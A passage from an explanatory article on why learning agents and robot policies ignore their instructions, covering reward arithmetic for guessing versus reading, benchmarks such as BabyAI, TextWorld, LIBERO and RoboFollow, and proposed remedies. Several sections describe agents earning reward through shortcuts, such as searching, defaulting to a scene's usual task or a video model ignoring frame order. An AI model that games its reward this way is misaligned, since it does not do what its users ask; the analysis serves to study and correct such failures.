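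Chan and colleagues also found a way for the agent to learn from wrong guesses. Suppose the instruction was "Go to the armor" and the agent reached a blue torch. After the episode, a program that can check the state of the game supplies the instruction that the agent did fulfil, "Go to the blue torch". The episode then enters the training data a second time with that instruction and a reward of 1, so the failed guess becomes a correct example for other words. In a larger room with seven objects, where a random pick would be right 14% of the time, an ordinary agent reached 8% and an agent with this help reached 80%. The help was almost as effective when the program gave it only during the first 1% of training. The agent earned the same reward for a guess as before, but it learned much more about the words from its guesses.

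### When guessing is the best policy

An agent that guesses can take the nearest object, while one that follows the instruction may have to look around, compare objects and walk further. If following the instruction takes long enough, guessing can be the best policy under the reward as written.

With no wrong-choice penalty, suppose that following takes d more steps than guessing. Discounting multiplies the follower's reward by an extra factor of γᵈ, so guessing gives the higher return when

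qγᵈ < 1/N, that is, when d > ln(qN) / ln(1/γ)

For three objects, an accuracy of 95% and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is ln(2.85)/ln(1/0.99), or about 104 steps. Guessing is the better policy only if following the instruction takes at least 105 steps longer than grabbing the nearest object. The threshold is about 64 steps with two objects and about 155 with five. Chaplot and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of at most 30 steps, so discounting couldn't make guessing better than following in their environment at 95% accuracy, or even at the 83% their agent reached.

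The threshold is very sensitive to the discount factor. Hill and colleagues used a value of 0.95 in the nonsense-name task, which lowers the threshold from 104 steps to about 20. A guesser can't save time by skipping the first phase, which lasts until the agent has received all the names or 30 seconds have passed, so it can save time only on the way to the object it lifts. Two of the designs learned to lift the right object 98% of the time, which suggests that the extra walking to reach it didn't make guessing more profitable.

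A time limit can have a similar effect. An agent that reads carefully may often run out of time, and its accuracy helps only in the episodes it finishes. With three objects and no penalty, an agent that always guesses quickly earns more than a 95% accurate agent only if the accurate agent finishes fewer than about 35% of its episodes.

Speed matters much more when a new episode starts immediately and the agent maximises its reward per step. Suppose one agent guesses among three objects in 15 steps, and another follows the instruction in 50 steps with 95% accuracy. In 3,000 steps, the guesser completes 200 episodes and gets about 67 of them right, while the follower completes 60 and gets 57 right. The guesser collects more reward, although it disobeys the instruction about 133 times and the follower only three times.

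The table compares these two invented agents under different objectives. The reward is 1 for the right object, there is no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99 for objectives that use one.

| What the agent maximises | Guesses in 15 steps | Follows in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per episode | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Discounted return within the episode | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Reward per step, with immediate restarts | 0.022 | 0.019 |
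| Discounted return that continues across restarts | 2.07 | 1.47 |

Standard episodic training uses the second objective. When an episode ends, the algorithm counts all later reward as zero, so an action gets no credit for making the next episode start sooner. Restarting the environment immediately, as in the 2017 DeepMind experiment, therefore doesn't by itself reward the agent for finishing quickly.

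The last two objectives apply when training treats a series of instructions as one continuing task. For example, an agent might have ten minutes in a warehouse and receive a new instruction after each object it picks up. Finishing quickly then leaves time for more attempts, and the learning algorithm counts the rewards from those attempts too. A developer can create this incentive accidentally by putting many short tasks into one long episode.

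If the two hypothetical agents maximise reward per step, a penalty of only about 0.075 for a wrong choice is enough to make following instructions better than guessing. At a penalty of 0.5, guessing among three objects earns zero reward on average, however fast the agent guesses.

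## Searching instead of reading

A guesser gets only one choice per episode. If a wrong choice doesn't end the episode, an agent can *search* instead, trying the options one after another until it gets the reward. With enough time a searcher always succeeds, so it can match the success rate of an agent that follows instructions perfectly, and its only disadvantage is that it takes longer.

In some tasks the agent must look up the instruction, for example by walking to a sign or opening a book. This takes time, so searching for the reward without reading the instruction may be faster.

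### Four doors and a sign

Suppose that the goal is behind one of four doors, each equally likely, and that trying a door takes 8 steps, including the walk to it. An agent that tries the doors in turn finds the goal after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, or 20 on average. A sign elsewhere names the right door. Reading it takes a detour of m steps, and walking to the right door takes 8 more. Both agents always get the reward, and reading is faster when

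m + 8 < 20, that is, when m < 12

With N doors and k steps per door, searching takes k(N + 1)/2 steps on average. Reading takes m + k steps, where m is the length of the detour to read the instruction, so it is faster when m < k(N − 1)/2. At 8 steps per door, reading is faster if the detour is under 4 steps with two doors, or under 36 with ten.

Now let the goal give a reward of 1 and let every step cost c. The difference in average reward is

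V(read) − V(search) = [1 − c(m + 8)] − [1 − 20c] = c(12 − m)

Changing c scales the difference in reward but can't reverse it. If the detour takes 5 steps, raising c from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the advantage of reading from 0.007 to 0.07. If it takes 15 steps, the same change raises the advantage of *searching* from 0.003 to 0.03. When c is 0, the two policies earn the same reward.

Discounting has a slightly different effect, because each further step of delay reduces the return by less than the one before. The searcher therefore gains more from finding the goal some number of steps early than it loses from finding it the same number of steps late. The threshold drops from 12 steps to about 11.6 at a discount factor of 0.99, and to about 8.1 at 0.9. With a 10-step detour, reading therefore gives the higher return at 0.99 (0.84 against 0.83), and searching does at 0.9 (0.20 against 0.17).

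A penalty for each wrong door has a larger effect. A searcher opens 1.5 wrong doors on average, so a penalty of p per door raises the threshold to 12 + 1.5p/c. If p is 0.1 and c is 0.01, reading is worth a detour of up to 27 steps. A short time limit also favors reading. If the episode ends after 24 steps, the searcher never reaches the fourth door, so it fails a quarter of the time, while the reader always succeeds if its detour takes at most 16 steps.

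When the agent receives the instruction along with its observations, m is zero, and following the instruction is faster than searching whenever there is more than one door. An agent that searches in such a task hasn't found the best policy.

### BabyAI's rules

BabyAI is a platform for training agents to follow instructions in a two-dimensional grid world. The instruction is part of what the agent receives at every step, so reading costs no time. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, gave their reinforcement learning agents a reward only for fully completing a task, and set it to

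1 − 0.9n/n_max

Here n is the number of steps the agent took and n_max is the time limit, which varies by task. Each step reduces the reward by 0.9/n_max, so an agent that succeeds on the last step still earns 0.1. There is no separate penalty for choosing the wrong object.

The platform's OpenDoor task closely resembles the four-door example. *baby ai game*, which documents an early version of the platform, describes a room with four different doors where the agent is told to open one, identified by its colour or location. In the regular mode, the episode ends once the agent has carried out the instruction, so opening a wrong door only wastes time. In a debug mode, it ends when the agent opens any door. The Farama Foundation's *Open Door*, a later documentation page, gives the same reward formula and a reward of 0 for failure.

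The table shows the average rewards for both modes, calculated with an invented 8 steps per door and a limit of 100 steps. An agent that ignores the instruction searches in the regular mode and guesses in the debug mode.

| Episode ends when the agent opens | Follows the instruction | Ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| the named door | 100% success, reward 0.93 | 100% success, reward 0.82 |
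| any door | 100% success, reward 0.93 | 25% success, reward 0.23 |

In the regular mode, following the instruction earns about 0.11 more than searching (0.9 × 12/100). Doubling the time limit would halve that difference. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also discounted by 0.99 in training, which would widen the 0.11 difference to about 0.18. Ending the episode at the first door has a much larger effect, because the searcher gets no further attempts.

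The searcher could also look perfect on the success rate that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report, which is the share of tasks completed within the time limit. They count a level as solved at 99%. In their GoToLocal level, the agent has to go to a named object in a room with several others. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* lists only two ways for the episode to end, reaching the object and running out of time. An agent that visited every object in turn could pass the 99% mark if the limit left it enough steps.

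The training times are some evidence that the agents learned some words. Reinforcement learning took between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes to solve GoToLocal, but only 261,000 to 334,000 to solve GoToRedBall, where the target is always the red ball. An agent could visit each object in turn without understanding any words, so learning to do that probably wouldn't take three or four times as long. But the agent would also have to learn to remember which objects it had visited. Episode length would be better evidence. The program that generates BabyAI's demonstrations has direct access to the meaning of each instruction, and it needs about 5 steps on average in GoToLocal. An agent that searched would usually take longer.

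### A building with a floor plan

Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which the agent must find the text before reading it. The agent has to enter the blue office, whose position changes from one building to the next. The text is a floor plan that shows where the blue office is. It is a description rather than an instruction, since the goal is always the same, but the agent has the same choice between reading and searching as with the sign.

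The main version is a grid world with two hallways of six rooms each and a floor plan at the bottom centre. The agent receives the plan as pixels and has to learn to read it. Some plans are pictures of the building. Others are phrases such as "the second office in the third row", or chains such as "right of the office right of the first office in the second row". A second, three-dimensional version has four offices and a sign behind a door.

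The agent gets +1 for entering the blue office, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 on every other step. It gets no reward for looking at the floor plan. An agent that enters the office on its 8th step finishes with a total of 0.3, and one that enters on its 20th step finishes with −0.9.

The agent first gets an episode to explore the building, and only the reward in the second episode, the evaluation episode, counts toward the objective. An agent can therefore check every room in the first episode and walk straight to the blue office in the second. This earns exactly as much as reading the plan, because the time spent exploring doesn't reduce the reward (c = 0 in the four-door example). Liu and colleagues designed the task this way to test whether an agent would learn to read when it didn't have to.

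With a training method called DREAM, the agent went to the floor plan during the free episode and then walked almost directly to the right office. It still made small, wasteful errors, such as trying to open a door before reaching it. When the researchers kept every description containing "3rd office in the 2nd row" out of training, the agent still found the offices those descriptions referred to. It also succeeded nearly every time in a building with twice the distance between neighbouring offices, although it had never received a written plan for that layout. Longer chains of relative steps were harder. An agent trained on descriptions with zero, one or three steps found the right office only about 37% of the time when a description had two. It ended up at the right office or a neighbouring one 80% of the time, so it was probably resolving part of the chain.

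Agents trained with three other methods, RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, did not learn to read the pictorial plans. They checked only some of the offices during the free episode and often failed to enter the right one afterwards. Searching every office would have earned as much as reading, but they didn't learn to do that either, even though every step in the evaluation episode carried a large penalty.

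### How reading gets credit

All four methods belong to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks of a familiar kind. RL² treats the free episode and the evaluation episode as one long episode and trains a single network with memory on it. VariBAD and IMPORT add auxiliary objectives to this design.

Suppose that early in training such an agent wanders to the floor plan. The image enters its memory, but the network hasn't learned to interpret it, so the agent does no better in the evaluation episode than if it had stayed away, and training doesn't reinforce the visit. The agent therefore doesn't learn to return, and the network gets few floor plans to learn from. Checking offices is probably easier to learn because an agent that stumbles on the blue office only has to go back there.

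DREAM avoids this circle by training two policies on different objectives. It relies on every training building having an identification number. The policy that handles the evaluation episode receives an encoding z of that number and learns to reach the blue office in each building without exploring. A limit on how much information z can carry pushes the network to drop everything the policy doesn't need, which should leave little more than the office's location.

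The exploration policy then learns to maximise

I(τ; z)

where τ is the record of the free episode and I is again mutual information, here the amount that the record reveals about z. A visit to the floor plan earns credit as soon as the image helps to predict z, even if the other policy couldn't yet make any use of a floor plan. In a new building, which has no identification number, the second policy relies on what the exploration has uncovered.

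Liu and colleagues also gave DREAM's evaluation policy demonstrations of the shortest route to the blue office. They don't describe doing the same for the single-policy methods, so the demonstrations may explain some of the difference in reward. But the exploration policy had no demonstrations, so it did not learn to visit the floor plan by imitation.

A full tour of the offices also reveals the location, so DREAM's objective doesn't specifically favour reading. Liu and colleagues varied the number of training buildings from 5 to 500, and the agent read the floor plan when there were 10 or more but went back to checking offices when there were only 5. With five known buildings, it only had to work out which one it was in, and a few rooms were enough for that. For example, if each room's colour were drawn independently from the six in use, the colours of two rooms would tell all five buildings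 apart about three times in four. This shortcut fails in a building the agent hasn't been trained on. Training on more buildings made the agent read without any change to the reward.

Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) separate credit in a related way in *Select-to-Act*. They use RTFM ("Read to Fight Monsters"), a game with written tips, only some of which apply at any moment. One policy selects a tip, and a second acts on it for a fixed number of steps. The first policy learns from the total reward over those steps, so it gets feedback on its choice of tip rather than on each move. Zhang and colleagues report that this beats earlier methods, which feed all the tips into a single policy at once.

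The selecting policy also earns a bonus when the chosen tip resembles the situations that followed, as measured in the network's own representation. This gives the policy something to learn from while game rewards are rare, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted on the tip. In principle, the policy could earn the bonus by choosing whichever sentence best matched what the agent was going to do anyway.

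### The unopened cookbook

Agents can also fail to look up instructions in text-only games. Tuli, Li and colleagues, in *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, studied cooking games in TextWorld, a platform where the agent reads descriptions and chooses from a list of written commands. The agent's first instruction is to examine a cookbook, which contains the recipe, but opening it earns no points. The agent earns points for collecting each ingredient in the recipe, completing each required cutting or cooking step, preparing the meal and eating it.

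Another version of the study, *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022), lists what each level requires. Levels 1 and 2 take place in one room and have a recipe with one ingredient. At level 1, the agent must take the ingredient and cut it, for a maximum of 4 points. At level 2, it must also cook the ingredient, for a maximum of 5 points.

Tuli and colleagues tested GATA, then a leading agent for these games, which continually updates a graph of its beliefs about the game world. They trained it on 20 or 100 games at each of the two levels and tested it on 20 others. In every setting, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of the 20 test games. When they trained GATA on games with the instructions removed, including the recipe, its scores hardly changed.

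GATA nevertheless collected a fair number of points, because the game awards points for correct steps whether or not the agent knows the recipe. It was much worse at finishing recipes: at level 2, the percentage it completed was only about half the percentage of available points it collected. For example, an agent that completed 30% of games and collected 60% of all points would average about 43% of the points in the games it failed, or roughly two points out of five. Earlier work on GATA had reported only points, which hid this gap. Searching probably works badly in the later stages of a recipe, since an agent can pick up one ingredient after another but can't uncook what it has wrongly cooked.

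Reading the recipe takes a single command in a one-room game, and GATA still had many points left to gain. Its neglect of the cookbook therefore looks like a failure of learning, not the best policy under the game's rewards. The cause may be the same circular problem that held back the single-policy agents in the office building. Opening the cookbook helps the agent earn reward only after it has learned to turn a recipe into commands, and it can't learn that from a cookbook it hardly ever opens.

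### Instructions as logical formulas

Tuli and colleagues changed both what the agent receives and what it is paid for. A program translates the game's instructions into *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include NEXT, for something that must hold at the next step, and EVENTUALLY, for something that must hold at some point. In a one-room game, the agent first receives

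NEXT cookbook-is-examined

Once it has opened the cookbook, it receives the recipe as a list of conditions joined by "and", for instance

(EVENTUALLY apple-in-player) ∧ (EVENTUALLY meal-in-player) ∧ (EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed)

The agent may meet these conditions in any order the game allows. After every step, the program removes the conditions the agent has met, which is called *progression*. If the agent must get a carrot and an apple and has just picked up the carrot, only the apple remains. The agent always has the list of remaining conditions, but it must work out unlisted steps, such as fetching a knife, for itself.

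The new reward adds 1 to the game's own points when the agent satisfies a formula and subtracts 1 when the agent violates one. A violation can also end the game. The definitions imply that progression never turns an EVENTUALLY condition into a violation, because a condition that hasn't yet come true might still come true later. The penalty and the early ending therefore apply only to the NEXT formula. If the agent's next command is anything other than opening the cookbook, it loses a point and the game ends. An agent that opens the cookbook and completes a level 2 recipe gets the 5 game points and a bonus of 2.

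This removes the incentive to search without reading, and it rewards the agent as soon as it opens the cookbook, before it can use a recipe. The agent could still collect this first bonus and ignore the contents, but it would have to complete the whole recipe to earn the second.

Tuli and colleagues report that the new agent, LTL-GATA, performs better than GATA. But LTL-GATA needs less skill in reading English, because a hand-built translator extracts the goals from the text. This was feasible because TextWorld's instructions are easy to parse. Freer language would need a more capable translator, and the agent would pursue any wrong goals the translator extracted.

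### When extra actions count as failure

An agent can earn reward by searching because the reward usually depends on the right thing happening, whatever else happens along the way. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents by a stricter rule. The agents act in CrafText, an open-ended world with instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". Crafting a furnace requires a wooden pickaxe and stone, which many other goals require too. Volovikova and colleagues warn that an agent may learn generic routines that earn reward without connecting them to the instruction. They therefore count an episode as a success only if the agent achieves everything the instruction names, triggers no extraneous achievements, and declares that it has finished, so an agent that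 worked through every achievement in turn would fail.

Under this rule, agents trained by reinforcement learning on the instructions alone succeeded in 10% to 19% of single-goal tasks and 8% of combined-goal tasks. Agents that also received step-by-step plans written by a language model succeeded in 34% to 44% of single-goal tasks and 21% of combined-goal tasks. An agent trained on human-written plans succeeded in 56% to 65% and 43%, respectively, which shows that a similar policy could complete at least some of the tasks the first group failed. But plans help an agent learn difficult skills as well as interpret the text, so these differences don't measure how often the first group ignored its instructions.

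Volovikova and colleagues also tested language models acting without a trained reinforcement learning policy, and the models performed much worse on combined instructions. They may have lost track of the instruction, or they may have understood it but been unable to carry out a long series of steps in an unfamiliar world. Removing the instruction, as Tuli and colleagues did with GATA, would help distinguish between these explanations.

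## When the instruction is not needed to earn the reward

An agent that guesses or searches instead of using the instruction usually loses reward or time. But it loses nothing by ignoring the instruction if each scene comes with only one task, because the scene already reveals what to do, or if the reward is the same whatever the instruction was.

### How much the scene reveals

Suppose a robot works in two kitchens equally often. In the first, the instruction is always "close the drawer". In the second, it is "put the bowl on the stove" half the time and "put the bowl in the drawer" the other half. A robot that ignores instructions can attempt the right task every time in the first kitchen and half the time in the second, so its best possible score is 75%.

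To generalise this, let p(s) be the share of episodes that take place in scene s, and p(t | s) the share of those episodes in which the task is t. A policy that receives only the scene attempts each task with some probability q(t | s), whatever the instruction. In scene s it attempts the right task with probability Σₜ q(t | s) p(t | s). This is a weighted average of the task shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value if the policy always attempts the most frequent task. Averaging over scenes gives a ceiling for any policy that sees only the scene:

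C = Σₛ p(s) maxₜ p(t | s)

The formula assumes that the robot attempts one task per episode and that completing one task never counts as completing another.

Guo and colleagues, who built the RoboFollow benchmark, measure the same property in bits. Their *scene entropy* is the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the initial scene:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here T is the task, with all paraphrases of an instruction counting as one task, and S is the scene. If there are K tasks with the same number of demonstrations each, and Kₛ of the tasks share scene s, the entropy simplifies to Σₛ (Kₛ/K) log₂ Kₛ and the ceiling to the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks.

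RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six initial scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four, so

H(T | S) = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.782 bits

C = 6/75 = 8%

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that includes the LIBERO-Goal tasks, averages only 0.880 bits over its four suites of ten tasks. Nearly all of that comes from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. In the Spatial and Object suites every task has its own scene, and in the Long suite only two tasks share one. A policy that never reads an instruction could therefore score up to 75% across LIBERO.

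Two scenes can have similar entropy but very different ceilings if some tasks are more common than others. A scene with four equally common tasks has 2 bits of entropy and a ceiling of 25%. A scene in which one task makes up 70% of the episodes, and ten others make up 3% each, has almost as much entropy (1.9 bits), but its ceiling is 70% because a robot can always do the common task.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the instructed task and completes whatever task it attempts. A policy that ignores the instruction then averages at most C, the highest success rate possible when guessing the task from the scene alone. Reading the instruction can add at most 1 − C to the best such policy's average reward. When every scene has only one task, C is 1 and reading adds nothing. A penalty for doing the wrong task wouldn't give the agent a reason to read, because an agent that always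 does the scene's only task never incurs it.

### Robots that do what the scene suggests

Policies trained and tested without instructions come close to the ceiling. *LangForce* reports one such policy for LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (another openly available vision-language-action model), all trained with instructions, and removed the text at test time. The table gives success rates without text.

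| LIBERO suite | Ceiling | Policy trained without text | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Goal | 10% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| Long | 90% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Average | 75% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 18.5% |

With instructions, all three pretrained models average between 94% and 97%. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT keeps most of its score, except in the one suite where the task can't be inferred from the scene. The low scores of π0 are harder to interpret, because it may rely more on instructions or an empty instruction may disrupt it.

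The same pattern appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, a policy trained without language succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with language.

A scene that reveals the task also limits how much imitation training can gain from language. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) proves that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy without language has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy with it. The paper then argues that training will settle on the policy without language because it is simpler. The bound is sound, but the argument about simplicity is more of a conjecture, since ignoring words may not be simpler for a pretrained model that already connects them with objects. Data from real robots also leave more uncertainty about the instruction than LIBERO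 does. On two large collections of demonstrations, *LangForce* reports losses of 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. It calls these comparable, but the first is about 60% higher.

Fang and colleagues then tested how models respond to new instructions in familiar scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the LIBERO layouts but assigns other feasible tasks, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of episodes and the scene's original training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

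The requested tasks in those scenes were new to the models, so some failures could have been due to a lack of skill. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the original task and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the share of episodes in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The presence of the familiar object had therefore kept the models from following some instructions that they were able to follow.

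The same OpenVLA-OFT model does use instructions when its training scenes made them necessary. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes an experiment by Xie and Alanwar in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. When the instruction was swapped at the start of an episode for that of another task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 97% of the time. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each carried out one default task.

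### Using the words as labels

RoboFollow shows that having many tasks per scene in a benchmark is not enough to ensure that a policy depends on its instructions. Its tasks fall into four families, which cover spatial relations, object properties, the path and orientation of a movement, and simple logic such as "if A then do B else do C". Guo and colleagues test each family under four conditions. The table gives π0.5's Intent Score, which doesn't penalize clumsiness, averaged over the four families.

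| Difference from training | With the instruction | With an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.1% | 14.9% |
| objects have changed places | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| instruction combines familiar words in a new way | 38.5% | 14.3% |
| both | 36.1% | 12.0% |

In familiar scenes, π0.5 completed about 90% of tasks with the instruction and 6% without it, which is below the 8% ceiling, so it clearly depended on the text. But in the third condition, the scene and the required movement were familiar and only the wording was new. For example, a robot that had learned to pick up the "rightmost cube" might now have to pick up the same object as the "red cube". In the path tasks, "avoid passing over the red slab" became "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route in this benchmark. π0.5's completion rate on those tasks fell from 81.3% to zero.

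A policy needs very little understanding to do well in the familiar scenes. When 16 tasks share a fixed layout, the instruction only has to pick out one of 16 memorised movements, which takes four bits. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the same behaviour on LIBERO-Goal, where altered instructions led a robot to carry out other tasks from its training that didn't satisfy the request. In another test, the robot chose the wrong object but used its camera to follow it skilfully to a new position.

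Training on more varied instructions helps somewhat. With five wordings per training task instead of one, π0.5's Intent Score on tasks about object properties rose from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the wording were new. It hardly changed when only the wording was new (31.6% and 32.0%). Guo and colleagues did not try varying the layout during training, which seems the most obvious way to stop a robot from associating a phrase with a fixed place on the table.

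### Forks in a route

A navigating agent can also succeed without responding much to its instructions. In *NAVBIND*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) built 3,252 test cases from 1,648 pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch of a building and then separate. Each pair yields up to two cases, one for each route the agent could have taken to the fork. Within a case, the agent's position and its history of images and movements stay fixed, and only the instruction varies. The two possible instructions describe the route so far identically but then call for different branches. The researchers kept only cases in which the two branches require different actions within the next four steps.

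The table compares four navigation models. "Success" is the officially reported rate of stopping near the destination on RxR-CE, a separate benchmark. The last column gives the share of cases in which each instruction made its own branch more likely.

| Model | Success | Same actions under both instructions | Both branches more probable when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% |
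| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but responds least to the instruction. Both branches became more probable when requested in 29.2% of cases, which is little better than the 25% or so expected if its probabilities shifted at random. On average, asking for a branch raised the probability that Uni-NaVid gave to each correct action by about 1.3%, while for StreamVLN the probability more than doubled.

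Four actions is a short window, and an agent that hesitates at a fork may still turn correctly a few steps later. The spliced instructions can also read unnaturally. StreamVLN gave the correct actions lower probability under spliced instructions than under the original ones, and the difference was about twice as large for routes from its training set, which suggests it had partly memorised which instruction went with which route. But these problems affected all four models, and three of them still changed their actions in most test cases.

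### Attempts to make instructions count

One group of remedies tries to strengthen the influence of the text without new demonstrations. *LangForce* trains one network in two ways at once. One branch predicts the robot's movements from the images alone and the other from the images and the instruction. An extra term in the training objective favours representations of the movement that help to predict the instruction better than the images alone do:

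log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the image. An action that is predictable from the image alone adds nothing to this term. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data, *LangForce* reports a success rate of 66.5%, up from 55.2% for the same kind of model without the method.

Fang and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and adjust its output. Their *counterfactual action guidance* computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

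a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the left based on the images alone, but only 2 cm to the left when it also has the instruction. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2 cm to the right. In the best version, a_without comes from a separately trained model that takes no language input. This version raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced the share of episodes in which it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Much of the improvement was in avoiding the wrong task, and guidance can't give the robot a skill it lacks.

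A few demonstrations of the neglected tasks may do more. Fang and colleagues gave 20 demonstrations of one task per scene to π0.5 on a real robot, and varied the number for the other tasks. The model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on four of the neglected tasks when it had no demonstrations of them, and in 22 of 40 when it had two demonstrations of each. Adding guidance to the two demonstrations raised this to 30 of 40.

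*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing contrast artificially by pairing a recorded movement with an instruction for something else and training a network to recognise such mismatches. The reward includes this network's output and a second network's estimate of whether a movement resembles the expert's. The robot then learns by *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses only the existing recordings. Some mismatched pairs are partly correct, since two instructions may begin with the same reach. Kondoh and colleagues therefore leave out the most similar instructions, and they treat a pair as uncertain rather than wrong if they replaced both its instruction and its movement.

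This reward depends on the instruction even when each recorded scene had only one task. Compared with π0.5, success on altered tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, rose from 55% to 63%, 10% to 26%, 17% to 46% and 17% to 29% in the four suites. Success fell in some of the other tests. When the objects looked different but the task stayed the same, it dropped from 89% to 80% in one suite and from 90% to 82% in another.

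Other researchers propose changes to how pretrained models are adapted to a benchmark. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that extensive training on one benchmark can raise scores while making a policy less sensitive to language, and recommends mixing in some of the original pretraining data. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that policies followed instructions better on 138 altered tasks when trained with an optimiser that favours weights where small changes raise the loss only a little.

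Guo and colleagues tested several remedies on RoboFollow, and none of them solved the problem. They replaced the vision-language model inside the robot policy with a stronger one, Qwen3-VL, which answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in the scene, while the model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three. But the policy built on Qwen3-VL scored only 67.9% for intent in familiar scenes and 14.8% when both layout and wording were new. Training it on questions and answers alongside the robot data did not fix this. *LangForce*, which uses the same kind of policy, scored 65.1% and zero in the same two conditions.

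They also tried classifier-free guidance, which Fang and colleagues' method is based on. It reduced π0.5's intent score in familiar scenes from 93.6% to 55.9% at a strength of 1.2, and to 43.6% at 1.5. Guo and colleagues think guidance needs the model to make a stable prediction from the images alone, which it can do when a scene has one usual task. With 16 tasks per scene, they think the model can only guess without the text, so amplifying the difference between its predictions with and without text mostly adds noise. This would explain why guidance helps on LIBERO-CF and hurts on RoboFollow, although the two groups also used different versions of it. RoboFollow's published tests do not include CounterAlign or guidance from a separately trained model.

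### What reward does to the habit

Most of the robot policies in these tests learned by imitation, without reward. The tests show that common training data make instructions unnecessary and that policies trained on such data often neglect instructions, but they don't show an agent exploiting a reward.

*VLA Grounder* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become a central tool for improving robot policies after imitation learning. If the reward checks the instructed task but each training scene has only one task, a policy can ignore the instruction without losing reward. Reinforcement learning then gives the policy no incentive to start following instructions it has learned to ignore, and it could further weaken the link between text and action.

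A good test of whether reinforcement learning makes a policy follow instructions more closely would give it swapped and empty instructions before and after training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) compares a robot model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The model's success rate in the training environment rose from 70.8% to 73.7%, and its scores on benchmarks outside that environment changed little or improved slightly. Either a steadier grip or closer attention to the instruction could produce these gains, so success rates alone can't show which one improved.

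More direct evidence comes from a model that answers questions about videos and does not act. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward mainly for correct answers. To test whether the model used the video, Xu shuffled the frames and measured how often its answer stayed the same. Rewarding correct answers made the model less sensitive to the order of events. On questions from outside the training set, its answer stayed the same 75% to 78% of the time for about the first 16 training steps, then 91% of the time roughly a dozen steps later. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

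Xu then subtracted a penalty λ whenever a correct answer was unchanged by shuffling. The share of unchanged answers settled at 0.67 with λ = 1 and at 0.48 with λ = 2. The same penalty brought the share down to 0.60 when it began before the sudden rise, but left it between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began after the behavior was established.

However, the penalty may not have made the model watch the video more carefully. A correct answer in the right format earns 1, so with λ = 1 a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With λ = 2 the correct answer earns −1. The model could therefore gain by answering wrongly, or by learning to detect shuffled frames and change its answer. Accuracy fell from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 and 0.55 with it. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, but the incentive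 to answer wrongly could also explain the drop. The study also has a single author and tests only one model, and the input the model neglected was the video, not the instruction.

Reinforcement learning can increase a model's use of an input as well as reduce it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) found that training in four interactive environments increased a model's attention to images and improved its answers to questions about them. In one of these environments, FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, so it needs to know where the holes are. Both effects would make sense if reward strengthens the use of inputs that success requires and lets the use of others decline.

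### A reward for winning, whatever the command

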